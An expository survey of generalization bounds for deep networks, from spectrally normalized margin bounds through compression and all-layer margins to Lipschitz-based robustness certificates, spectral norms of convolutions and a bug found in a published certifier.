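Take a ReLU network with $K$ weight matrices and no biases, trained on $n$ independent examples whose inputs have length at most $B$. Let $\hat R_\gamma$ be the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set,

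$$\text{test error}\le\hat R_\gamma+\tilde O\left(\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\prod_{k=1}^K\|W_k\|_2\,\left(\sum_{k=1}^K\left(\frac{\|W_k\|_{2,1}}{\|W_k\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The norm $\|W_k\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $W_k$, each of which holds one unit's incoming weights. The last factor of the complexity term measures how much weight the layers contain beyond the direction each layer stretches most. One can also subtract a fixed reference matrix, such as the identity for a residual network, from each $W_k$ before taking this norm. The $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithms.

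*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that dividing the product by the margin is essential. If we double every weight in a five-layer network, all scores and margins grow 32-fold. A bound that contained $1/\gamma$ without the product would then shrink 32-fold, even though the predictions stay the same. The product also grows 32-fold, so its ratio to the margin does not change.

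Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, obtained a similar bound by a shorter proof:

$$\text{test error}\le\hat R_\gamma+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2K^2h\ln(Kh)\,\prod_k\|W_k\|_2^2\,\sum_k\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|_2^2}+\ln\frac{Kn}{\delta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

Here $h$ is the largest number of units in any layer and $\|W_k\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. The ratio $\|W_k\|_F^2/\|W_k\|_2^2$, called the stable rank, is 1 if the matrix stretches only one direction and $h$ if an $h\times h$ matrix stretches all directions equally. After taking the square root, this bound is also proportional to the product divided by $\gamma\sqrt n$. Bartlett and colleagues show that it never improves on theirs, apart from logarithms. The two bounds are equal if the incoming weight vectors of all units in the network have the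 same Euclidean norm and all layers have the same norms.

Even a perfectly tight product does not guarantee a useful bound. Suppose a network has five orthogonal $100\times100$ weight matrices, so the product is 1, and suppose the margin is as large as $B$. The last factor in Bartlett and colleagues' bound is then $5^{3/2}\cdot100\approx1{,}118$, and the complexity term falls below 1 only with more than 1.25 million examples. This calculation omits constants and logarithms, which in a version of the theorem with explicit constants multiply the term by about 5,800 for 60,000 examples and layers of at most 784 units.

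For comparison, Neyshabur and colleagues give a bound based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. This bound is about $Kh/\sqrt n$ whatever the weights are, so for the same network it falls below 1 at 250,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the best case, where the product times $B/\gamma$ is about 1, their spectral margin bound is smaller than the VC bound only if $\|W_k\|_F$ is well below $\sqrt{h/K}\,\|W_k\|_2$. Layers that strongly stretch only a few directions meet this condition, but orthogonal layers do not, because their Frobenius norm is $\sqrt h$ times their spectral norm.

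The bounds can still rank tasks by difficulty. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, without normalization or regularization, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones. The product closely followed the gap between test and training error, except that it kept growing after the gap levelled off. Dividing by the margin removed this growth. They also divided each training example's margin by the complexity factors in the bound. The resulting margins were much larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, and those for CIFAR-100 were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels.

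### What slack costs in training examples

Both complexity terms are proportional to the product divided by $\sqrt n$. If the product is $s$ times larger than the true Lipschitz constant, reducing either term to the value it would have with the true constant requires $s^2$ times as many examples. A product 1,000 times too large therefore requires a million times as many examples.

The product of spectral norms is, by a cautious estimate, 14,000 times too large for Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer MNIST network. Offsetting that factor in a spectral margin bound would take about 200 million times as many examples, or about 12 trillion instead of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

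### Why a tighter Lipschitz constant does not fit

The proofs of spectral margin bounds use the product to bound how much the network's output changes when its weights change. The Lipschitz constant only bounds how much the output changes when the input changes, so a tighter upper bound on it, for instance from LipSDP, cannot replace the product in these proofs.

Neyshabur and colleagues' proof uses the PAC-Bayes framework, which bounds the average error of a network whose weights have random noise added to them. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound contains the squared length of the weight vector divided by $2\sigma^2$, so larger noise gives a better guarantee. To carry the guarantee over to the network without noise, they need a noise level that, with probability at least one half, changes no score by more than $\gamma/4$ at any input. They find it with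 a perturbation bound. If noise changes $W_k$ by $U_k$, and no $\|U_k\|_2$ exceeds $\|W_k\|_2/K$, the output changes by at most

$$eB\,\prod_{k=1}^K\|W_k\|_2\,\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{\|U_k\|_2}{\|W_k\|_2}.$$

The earlier layers can stretch the input before it reaches $U_k$, and the later layers can stretch the error that $U_k$ adds, so each term in the sum contains the product of the norms of all the layers except layer $k$. When this product is large, $\sigma$ must be small, which makes the bound large.

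The diagonal pair from earlier, $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(3,0.5)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(0.5,3)$, shows that this inequality can fail if we replace the product with the Lipschitz constant. The product is 9 and the Lipschitz constant is 1.5. For the input $(1,0)$, the hidden layer is $(3,0)$ and the output is $(1.5,0)$. Adding a small weight $\varepsilon>0$ from the first input to the second hidden unit changes the hidden layer to $(3,\varepsilon)$ and the output to $(1.5,3\varepsilon)$, so the output moves by $3\varepsilon$. The perturbation bound allows a change of $e\cdot9\cdot\varepsilon/3\approx8.2\varepsilon$. With 1.5 in place of 9, it would allow only $1.4\varepsilon$, which is less than the actual change. The network is insensitive to its input only because each layer shrinks what the other stretches, and a small change to one weight can let a signal bypass the shrinking.

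Bartlett and colleagues' proof has the same obstacle. They construct a finite list of networks such that every network in a class gives nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as some network on the list. A shorter list gives a better bound. They build the list by replacing the weight matrices one at a time with approximations, and each replacement introduces an error that later layers can magnify. The product of spectral norms bounds this magnification for every network in the class.

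Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, state that such a proof needs, in general, a bound on the size of each hidden layer's output and a Lipschitz constant for the map from each hidden layer to the final loss. These bounds must hold for every network in a class chosen before seeing the training data. LipSDP, applied to a trained network, bounds only that network's Lipschitz constant from input to output.

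Rescaling the hidden units can tighten these bounds. Both theorems hold for all networks at once, so after training we can replace a ReLU network with a rescaled version that computes the same function and apply either theorem to that version. Kuang and colleagues reduced the product for their MNIST network by 18%, which would reduce the number of examples needed for the same bound by a third if the other factors stayed the same. However, rescaling also changes the other norms in the bound, so it is better to minimize the whole complexity term than the product alone.

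### Why the product is unavoidable for the whole class

For the class of all networks whose product is at most $r$, no proof can avoid a factor of $r$ in the class's Rademacher complexity. This quantity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Give each training input a random label $\epsilon_i$, either 1 or −1, and find the function $f$ in the class that maximizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_if(x_i).$$

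The Rademacher complexity is the average of this maximum over all choices of labels. Bartlett and colleagues proved that this complexity is at least a constant times $rB/\sqrt n$ for ReLU networks with one output and at least two units per hidden layer, if all inputs have length $B$.

The proof writes a linear function as a deep ReLU network. For any vector $a$,

$$a^\top x=\mathrm{ReLU}(a^\top x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a^\top x).$$

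The first layer computes $a^\top x$ and $-a^\top x$, the middle layers pass on the two ReLU outputs unchanged, and the last layer subtracts one from the other. The first matrix has spectral norm $\sqrt2\,\|a\|$, the middle ones have norm 1 and the last has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is $2\|a\|$. The class therefore contains every linear function with $\|a\|\le r/2$. The best of these fits the random labels with a value of

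$$\frac{r}{2n}\left\|\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_ix_i\right\|.$$

The random signs make the length of this sum about $B\sqrt n$, which gives the stated rate.

In these linear networks, the product is only twice the true Lipschitz constant. The theorem therefore shows that a limit on the product alone still allows networks whose Lipschitz constants are nearly as large as that limit, not that a network needs more data because its product is loose. A better bound must use more information about the trained network or its data. The lower bound matches only the product, so the theorem leaves open whether the other factors in the upper bound are necessary.

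### Lipschitz continuity alone needs too much data

Another option is to ignore the layers and consider the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, where $L$ is any valid upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. However, this class is enormous when the inputs have many dimensions.

Suppose the sign of a classifier's score decides between two classes, the score has Lipschitz constant $L$, and inputs are points in a cube with side 1. To change the score from $\gamma$ to $-\gamma$, the input must move at least $2\gamma/L$. If $L=2\gamma$, this distance is 1, which is also the smallest distance between two corners of the cube. For any labelling of the corners, some function with Lipschitz constant $L$ then fits every label with margin $\gamma$. With 784 pixels, the cube has $2^{784}\approx10^{236}$ corners, so a function with a small Lipschitz constant and a good margin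 can still memorize more images than any training set could contain.

The uncertainty also shrinks slowly as examples are added. If $n$ examples are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional cube, the distance from a new input to the nearest example is of order $n^{-1/d}$, so the Lipschitz constant $L$ determines the function's value there only to within about $L\,n^{-1/d}$. Halving this uncertainty takes $2^d$ times as many examples, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and about a million times as many in 20. Halving the complexity term of a spectral margin bound takes 4 times as many examples in any dimension, because the limits on the weight matrices leave a much smaller class of functions.

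Real images do not fill the cube evenly. They lie near a lower-dimensional surface, and its dimension may be the one that matters. Using that dimension reduces the problem but does not remove it. Wei and Ma (2019) note in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification via an All-Layer Margin* that earlier bounds by Sokolić and others, based on the distance an input can move before its label changes, grow exponentially with the dimension of this surface.

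### Noise stability and compression

The class of networks defined by spectral norms alone is too large, so later bounds also use measurements of how the trained network behaves on its training data. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) measure how errors inside a network shrink or grow on the way to the output.

They start from the idea that a network generalizes if a much simpler one can imitate it. Suppose a network $g$ has $q$ adjustable parameters, each with $r$ possible values, and its scores differ from those of the trained network by at most $\gamma$ on the training data. With high probability, the test error of $g$ is then at most

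$$\hat R_\gamma+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\log r}{n}}\right),$$

where $\hat R_\gamma$ belongs to the original network. How far we can compress a layer depends on how much the later layers magnify the compression error. If we assume that every layer magnifies it by its full spectral norm, we get Neyshabur and colleagues' bound.

This assumption is usually far too pessimistic. Take a $100\times100$ matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. A signal along the leading direction grows 10-fold. Random noise spreads over all 100 directions, so its squared length grows on average by a factor of $(100+99)/100=1.99$, and its length grows only about 1.4-fold. The noise becomes about seven times smaller relative to the signal, whereas using the spectral norm for both amounts to assuming that the noise also grows 10-fold. Arora and colleagues saw the same effect in VGG-19, a 19-layer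 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They added noise with 10% of the signal's length at various layers, and its relative size fell rapidly in later layers.

They measure this with the layer cushion, the largest number $\mu_k$ for which

$$\|W_ka\|\ge\mu_k\,\|W_k\|_F\,\|a\|$$

for every vector $a$ that the training data send into layer $k$. For the $100\times100$ matrix, the cushion is 0.71 if all signals lie along the leading direction, and about 0.1 for a typical random vector. The interlayer cushion $\mu_{k\to}$ is a similar measure for the Jacobians from layer $k$ to the layers above it. With $c$ for the largest factor by which ReLU shrinks a hidden vector on the training data, the complexity term becomes

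$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{c^2K^2\,\max_x\|f(x)\|^2\,\sum_k\frac{1}{\mu_k^2\,\mu_{k\to}^2}}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

The theorem uses the largest output on the training data in place of $B$ times the product, which is the largest output that the spectral norms allow. It also requires that noise switch so few ReLU units that the network stays almost linear.

Arora and colleagues compress a layer by choosing random matrices of ones and minus ones before training and storing only the layer's inner products with them. The resulting errors behave like random noise, so the cushions apply. The table shows the parameter counts from their theorem for some layers of VGG-19, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth.

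| Layer | Actual parameters | Effective parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

The later layers, which contain most of the parameters, compress very well. The early ones do not, and for layers 4 and 6 the theorem's effective parameter count is several times larger than the actual count. The seven layers together have about 4.2 million effective parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the guarantee is still vacuous, but it is orders of magnitude better than the bounds based on products of norms. On the same scale, where the quantities are squared, Bartlett and colleagues' bound was about $10^{15}$, far above the parameter count.

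The new bound also changes with training roughly as it should. It kept improving after the training error had almost reached zero, and so did the test error. An AlexNet trained on true labels had larger cushions than one trained on random labels.

The main drawback is that the guarantee covers only the compressed network. The trained network could in principle behave differently on unseen data, because the two networks need to agree only on the training set. Arora and colleagues left open whether the noise stability measured on training data also holds on unseen data.

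### Extending the guarantee to the original network

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, proved that it does, under an extra condition, and so obtained a bound for the original network. They also use PAC-Bayes, but with a weaker requirement on the random noise. Neyshabur and colleagues need a single draw of noise to be harmless at every input, including the one it affects most, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter need only that most draws are harmless at each input. Random noise is unlikely to line up with a given input's most sensitive directions, so the network tolerates much more noise under the weaker requirement.

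The proof starts from three quantities measured on the training data: the lengths of the hidden vectors, the norms of the Jacobians between layers, and the distance of each unit's input from zero. It then extends these measurements to unseen data one layer at a time. If the conditions on these quantities hold for every layer up to a given one on most unseen inputs, noise in the weights changes the next layer only slightly, so the next condition can carry over too. Each step adds to the bound, which introduces a factor proportional to the depth.

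The result contains no product of spectral norms. In MNIST networks with 40 units per layer, the terms with hidden vectors and Jacobians were mostly between 1 and 100 and grew with depth $D$ as $1.57^D$. The corresponding term with the product of spectral norms ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 and grew as $2.15^D$. At these rates, adding 20 layers would multiply the ratio of the product term to the Jacobian terms by about 540.

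The drawback is a term that contains the reciprocal of the smallest input to any ReLU unit on any training example. If that input is close to zero, a little noise can switch the unit on or off, and the proof does not allow for this. Some unit almost always has an input close to zero, so the term is huge. As a result, the full bound was orders of magnitude larger than the earlier ones for most depths that Nagarajan and Kolter tested, and smaller only for networks with 28 layers. When they ignored the half of the units in each layer with the smallest inputs, the term fell to about 100, but the theorem does not permit leaving units out, so the resulting bound is hypothetical.

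### Jacobians on the training data

The Jacobian-based bound of Wei and Ma avoids this term by using smooth activations in place of ReLU. Let $t$ be the largest length of any input or hidden vector on the training data and $\sigma$ the largest spectral norm of any Jacobian between two layers there, with both at least 1. For a network with $K$ weight matrices that classifies all training examples with margin at least $\gamma$, the main part of the simplified bound is

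$$\tilde O\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}+K^3\sigma^2\right)\left(1+\sum_k\|W_k\|_{2,1}^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}\right).$$

A smaller term contains sums of the absolute weights. The bound uses the measured values $\sigma$ and $t$ in place of the product of spectral norms, and it does not depend explicitly on the width.

Using values measured on the training data is not straightforward, because the class of networks must not depend on those data. Wei and Ma solve this by changing the loss function. Let $z$ be the original loss, between 0 and 1. They replace it with

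$$\tilde z=1+(z-1)\,s_1s_2\cdots,$$

where each $s_i$ is a soft switch for one hidden vector's length or one Jacobian's norm. A switch equals 1 as long as its quantity stays below a chosen limit, then falls gradually to 0 as the quantity rises to twice the limit. On the training data all the switches equal 1, so the loss does not change. At an input where the network is too steep, some switch is 0 and the new loss is 1, as if the network had made a mistake there. The new loss is never lower than the original, so a bound on it also limits the test error. It is also flat wherever the network is very steep, which keeps its sensitivity to each layer under control at all inputs.

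The drawback is the term $K^3\sigma^2$, which does not shrink as the margin grows. For ten layers, $K^3$ is 1,000. Wei and Ma explain that much of this term comes from simplifying the theorem, whose full version treats every pair of layers separately. Another part comes from the activations, because the slope of a smooth activation changes with its input. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, and adapting the method to them makes the bound depend again on the reciprocal of the units' inputs.

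### The all-layer margin

The later paper by Wei and Ma changes the definition of the margin instead of the loss. The ordinary margin is the gap between output scores. The all-layer margin measures how much we have to disturb all the layers together before the network misclassifies an example. If $f_k$ is the function that layer $k$ computes and $h_0=x$, the disturbed network computes

$$h_k=f_k(h_{k-1})+\delta_k\,\|h_{k-1}\|,$$

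and the all-layer margin $m(x,y)$ is the smallest value of $\sqrt{\sum_k\|\delta_k\|^2}$ that changes a correct prediction. It is 0 if the network is already wrong.

With this definition, the later layers no longer magnify the effect of a change in the weights. If we replace $W_k$ with a matrix at spectral distance $\varepsilon$ from it, the output of that layer changes by at most $\varepsilon\|h_{k-1}\|$. Changing $\delta_k$ by at most $\varepsilon$ cancels this difference before it reaches the next layer, so the all-layer margin changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The ordinary margin could change by $\varepsilon$ times the product of the norms of all the other layers.

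The complexities of the layers therefore add up instead of multiplying. If $C_k$ is the complexity of layer $k$, which depends on the norms of its weight matrix, a network with no training errors satisfies

$$\text{test error}\lesssim\frac{\sum_kC_k}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{m(x_i,y_i)^2}}\;\log^2n$$

with high probability, apart from a term of order $(\log n)/n$. The average over examples also means that a few sensitive examples need not determine the whole bound, as they do when a theorem uses the largest Jacobian norm.

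Applying the theorem requires a proven lower limit on $m$, but a search for small disturbances that change the prediction can only give an upper limit. Using that upper limit in the theorem could make the bound too small. Wei and Ma therefore derive a lower limit from the ordinary margin, the hidden vectors and the Jacobians at each training example. They also give a version for ReLU networks that does not contain the reciprocals of the units' inputs. Their training method based on the all-layer margin improved the test performance of image classifiers on the CIFAR datasets.

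Yin and others had shown that bounds on adversarial test error must contain a product of norms if they are derived from the ordinary margin with standard Rademacher methods. Wei and Ma's approach also avoids this limitation, because it can define the all-layer margin for the worst perturbation of each input.

### Work from 2024 to 2026

More recent work replaces some of the worst-case steps, but the product often reappears when researchers want a formula in terms of the weights. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) replaces Neyshabur and colleagues' perturbation bound with a linear approximation based on the Jacobian of the output with respect to each layer's weights. This lowers one factor in the bound from $h^2$, for layers of $h$ units, to the number of outputs. For a classifier with ten classes and 1,000 units per layer, that factor falls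 from a million to ten. However, the linear approximation ignores higher-order effects of the noise, and bounding the new Jacobian by spectral norms gives $B$ times the product of the norms of all the other layers.

*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) studies training with a penalty on the Jacobian. Its bounds still contain a term that is exponential in depth, which the paper attributes to the worst-case Lipschitz property of deep networks. *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (2024) narrows the class of networks by limiting the rank of each weight matrix as well as its spectral norm.

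For transformers, *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) improves the dependence on the number of layers $L$ from $C^LL^{3/2}$ in earlier bounds, where $C$ is a constant, to $\sqrt L$ when only the layers' spectral norms are limited. With $C=2$ and 12 layers, these factors are about 170,000 and 3.5. The comparison holds under matched constraints, so the new bound may not be smaller for every individual transformer. Bartlett and colleagues' lower bound does not apply to transformers because it concerns fully connected ReLU networks.

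*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives a bound from a quantity it calls Riemannian Dimension and shows that this bound can be exponentially smaller than a spectral margin bound. Part of the gain comes from keeping terms of the form $\log(1+x)$, which norm-based bounds replace with the larger $x$. For $x=1{,}000$, the logarithm is about 6.9. The result compares two upper bounds and does not show how close either is to the actual gap between training and test error.

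### Bounds that grow with the training set

Spectral margin bounds sometimes get worse with more data, though a generalization bound should improve. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST subsets of different sizes. They updated the weights after every example and stopped when the network classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10. Fixing the margin makes the networks comparable across subset sizes. The table converts the growth rates they found into the effect of ten times as much data.

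| Quantity | Growth with $n$ | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | $n^{-0.43}$ | 2.7 times smaller |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | at least $n^{0.4}$ | at least 2.5 times larger |
| Product of spectral norms | $n$ | 10 times larger |
| Both spectral margin bounds | at least $n^{0.68}$ | at least 4.8 times larger |

The product grew in proportion to $n$, which more than cancelled the factor of $1/\sqrt n$. Choosing a larger margin for the bounds did not remove the growth. The bounds improved with larger training batches, so the problem depends on the training procedure.

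Some of this growth may come from a steeper network rather than a looser bound. In Khromov and Singh's experiments, a larger training set also raised the largest Jacobian norm on the data, though less than it raised the product. A network that has to separate more examples may need to be steeper in some places, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the deeper problem is uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds. It bounds the gap between training and test error for all functions in a class at once. Shrinking the class can tighten the bound, and the smallest class contains only the functions that the training algorithm produces, all with a test error of at most some small $\epsilon$. They constructed examples in which even this class gives a bound above $1-\epsilon$, so the guarantee is almost vacuous although every function in the class generalizes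 well. They explain that the learned decision boundaries are simple on a large scale but have microscopic irregularities, which hardly affect the test error but make the uniform convergence bound large. These results leave open whether the technique works for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on the squared weights.

One of their examples is a linear classifier. Because it has a single weight matrix, its product bound equals its Lipschitz constant, yet uniform convergence still gives an almost vacuous guarantee.

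## Robustness certificates computed from the product

A robustness certificate can use any valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant in place of the product of spectral norms, whereas the proofs of spectral margin bounds cannot.

### From a margin to a certified radius

Suppose a network predicts class $i$ because $f_i(x)$ is its highest score. For another class $j$, the difference $f_i-f_j$ is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position $i$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$. If the input moves by $\delta$, the score vector moves by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so the difference changes by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. Class $j$ cannot overtake class $i$ until this change reaches $f_i(x)-f_j(x)$. The prediction therefore stays the same at every distance below

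$$r=\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Fazlyab and colleagues prove this geometrically, by measuring the distance from the score vector to the nearest tie. For example, if the two highest scores are 5 and 3, the nearest tie is at 4 and 4. The distance is $\sqrt2$, which is the margin of 2 divided by $\sqrt2$.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for other distances. The factor $\sqrt2$ becomes 2 if we measure both inputs and scores by their largest coordinate change, and 1 if we measure them by the sum of the absolute coordinate changes.

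Scaling up the last layer improves neither the certificate nor the spectral margin bounds, because it increases the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor.

The factor $\sqrt2$ allows for the worst case, in which one score falls and the other rises as fast as the network's overall Lipschitz constant permits. We can avoid this assumption by bounding each difference of two scores directly. If $w_i$ is row $i$ of the last weight matrix, the difference $f_i-f_j$ has Lipschitz constant at most

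$$L_{ij}=\|w_i-w_j\|\,\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\|W_k\|_2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r=\min_{j\ne i}\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{L_{ij}}.$$

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses this form. The resulting radius is at least as large as the one from the product bound and the $\sqrt2$ formula, because $\|w_i-w_j\|$ is at most $\sqrt2\,\|W_K\|_2$.

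The gain can be large if one class has much larger weights than the others. For example, a last matrix with rows $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,10)$ has spectral norm 10.05. If the scores are 5, 4 and 0 and the norms of the earlier layers multiply to 1, the $\sqrt2$ formula gives a radius of 0.07. The pairwise form gives $1/1.41\approx0.71$ for the second class and $5/10.05\approx0.50$ for the third, so the radius is the smaller value, 0.50. The third class sets the radius even though it has the lowest score, because its score can change the fastest.

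### The radius for AlexNet

The product that Scaman and Virmaux computed for AlexNet is $3.62\times10^7$. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that an image has a margin of 10. Then

$$r=\frac{10}{\sqrt2\times3.62\times10^7}\approx2\times10^{-7}.$$

Most image files store colour values in steps of $1/255\approx0.004$, so changing one colour value of one pixel by a single step moves the image about 20,000 times the certified radius. The certificate therefore covers no image stored in this way except the original.

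Certifying even that single step would require a margin of about 200,000, or a Lipschitz bound of at most 1,800 at the same margin of 10. At that margin of 10, certifying a radius of 0.141, a common target for CIFAR-10 classifiers, would require a bound of about 50.

### Tiny certificates are not evidence of fragility

If the computed norms are correct, AlexNet's certificate guarantees that no change smaller than $2\times10^{-7}$ alters the prediction. It does not establish what larger changes do, so the network may be fragile or robust at that image.

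The certificate can shrink even when the network's function stays the same. Rescaling one hidden unit of the ten-unit network raised its product from 10 to about 300. If that network were part of a classifier, the same rescaling could cut its certified radius 30-fold without changing any predictions.

Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network may be robust to every perturbation even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because the distance to its decision boundary has an exact formula, but that distance may be tiny. A certificate also does not show that a prediction is correct, since a network can give the same wrong answer throughout a neighbourhood. Certified accuracy therefore counts a certified image only if the network classifies it correctly.

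Showing that a prediction is fragile requires an attack that finds a nearby input with a different prediction. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports results from both certificates and attacks for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained for certification. At a radius of 0.141, certificates cover 46.1% of the test images, and attacks change the prediction for at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% are neither certified nor successfully attacked.

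Underestimating the Lipschitz constant is a more serious problem, because the resulting certificate may be false. Suppose the true constant is 10, the software computes 5, and the margin is 10. The software certifies a radius of 1.41, although the formula justifies only 0.71. The larger radius may still hold for a given image, but the calculation does not prove it.

### Bounding a spectral norm from above

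Power iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from below, is one source of such errors. Tobler and colleagues point out that the method may never find the direction of greatest stretch if the starting vector is perpendicular to it.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. Start with $A_0=W$ and repeatedly compute $A_t=A_{t-1}^\top A_{t-1}$. Each step squares all the singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never below the largest one. Undoing the repeated squaring gives

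$$\|W\|_2\le\|A_t\|_F^{1/2^t}.$$

As $t$ grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum and the bound becomes tight. For the $3\times2$ matrix $W_1$ in the first example network, the true norm is 2.9618. The Frobenius norm gives a bound of 3, which one Gram step lowers to 2.9623. One round of power iteration gives 2.944, which is too low to be an upper bound.

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, compared Gram iteration with power iteration on 100 random $2000\times1000$ matrices. Gram iteration always converged in fewer than 15 steps, while power iteration took at least 90 and sometimes 5,000. Each Gram step takes more computation than a power iteration step because it multiplies whole matrices, but Gram iteration still reached the same precision in less time.

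### The norm of a convolution

A convolution applies one small kernel at every position of an image. Written as a matrix, the first convolution of a typical ImageNet classifier has about 800,000 rows and 150,000 columns. Miyato and colleagues avoided this matrix in their spectral normalization by reshaping the kernel into a small matrix with one row per output channel and computing the small matrix's norm instead.

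The reshaped kernel and the convolution have different norms. For example, a $3\times3$ kernel of ones with one input and one output channel reshapes to a row of nine ones, which has norm 3. On an image of constant brightness, the convolution adds nine equal values at every position, so it multiplies the image by 9 if we ignore the edges. The norms differ because the reshaped matrix describes how one patch affects one output position and does not account for the overlap between neighbouring patches.

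The norm of the reshaped kernel never exceeds the convolution's true norm, because the convolution's full matrix contains the reshaped kernel as a block of rows, padded with zeros. In *Fantastic Four*, Singla and Feizi (2019) proved that for a kernel of height $h$ and width $w$, the true norm is at most $\sqrt{hw}$ times the reshaped norm, and a kernel of all ones reaches this limit. They proved the same for three other ways of reshaping the kernel, so the smallest of the four limits is a valid upper bound. Their proof assumes circular padding, in which the image wraps around at its edges.

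Singla and Feizi's figures imply that the reshaped norm is between 1.6 and 3.9 times too small for the convolutions of a trained ResNet-18. In a plain chain of these 17 layers, the product would be about 2 million times too small, and every certified radius would be too large by the same factor. Their own bound is between 1.02 and 1.8 times too large per layer, which would make the product about 60 times too large. The reshaped norm may still be adequate for stabilizing training, which doesn't rely on a guarantee.

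Circular padding also allows an exact calculation of a convolution's spectral norm. The Fourier transform splits the convolution's matrix into one small matrix for each frequency, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. The convolution's norm is the largest spectral norm among these small matrices. Sedghi and colleagues computed the singular values of all these matrices directly, which is slow, whereas Delattre and colleagues applied Gram iteration to them in parallel. The table gives the resulting bounds for a whole ResNet-18, relative to the value from 100 power iterations on the zero-padded convolutions.

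| Method | Guarantee for each norm | Relative bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration on the convolution | approaches from below | 1 | 0.71 s |
| Fourier transform, all singular values | exact for circular padding | 1.47 | 185 s |
| Fourier transform, Gram iteration | upper bound for circular padding | 1.47 | 0.04 s |
| Singla and Feizi's bound, by power iteration | none | 88 | 0.50 s |

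The last row has no guarantee because power iteration can underestimate the four small norms in Singla and Feizi's formula. For one layer, Delattre and colleagues obtained a bound of 2.03 this way, although the reference method had found a stretch of 2.05. The theorem is correct, but the software evaluated it with underestimated norms, which made the bound invalid.

Most networks use zero padding, for which the circular norm is only an approximation. But a zero-padded convolution is equivalent to surrounding the image with zeros, applying a circular convolution to the larger image and discarding the extra outputs. Neither adding zeros nor discarding outputs can lengthen a vector, so the circular norm at the larger size is a valid upper bound. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (Runkel, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) proves this for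 convolutions that filter each channel separately. The bound also holds for convolutions that skip positions, though it is looser. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) derives another bound for zero padding from the circular case, provided the image is large enough compared with the kernel.

### Software errors and a verified certifier

A certifier based on correct mathematics can still contain programming errors. Tobler and colleagues found three exploitable faults in a certifier that Leino and others released with a training method for robust networks.

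One fault was in the power iteration, where the program added $10^{-9}$ to a vector's length before rescaling it, to avoid dividing by zero. In a layer with very small weights, the vector can be shorter than $10^{-9}$, and the program then underestimates the norm. To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. This changes neither the function nor the true product of norms, but the certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found perturbations within that radius that changed the prediction for 8,682 of the certified test images.

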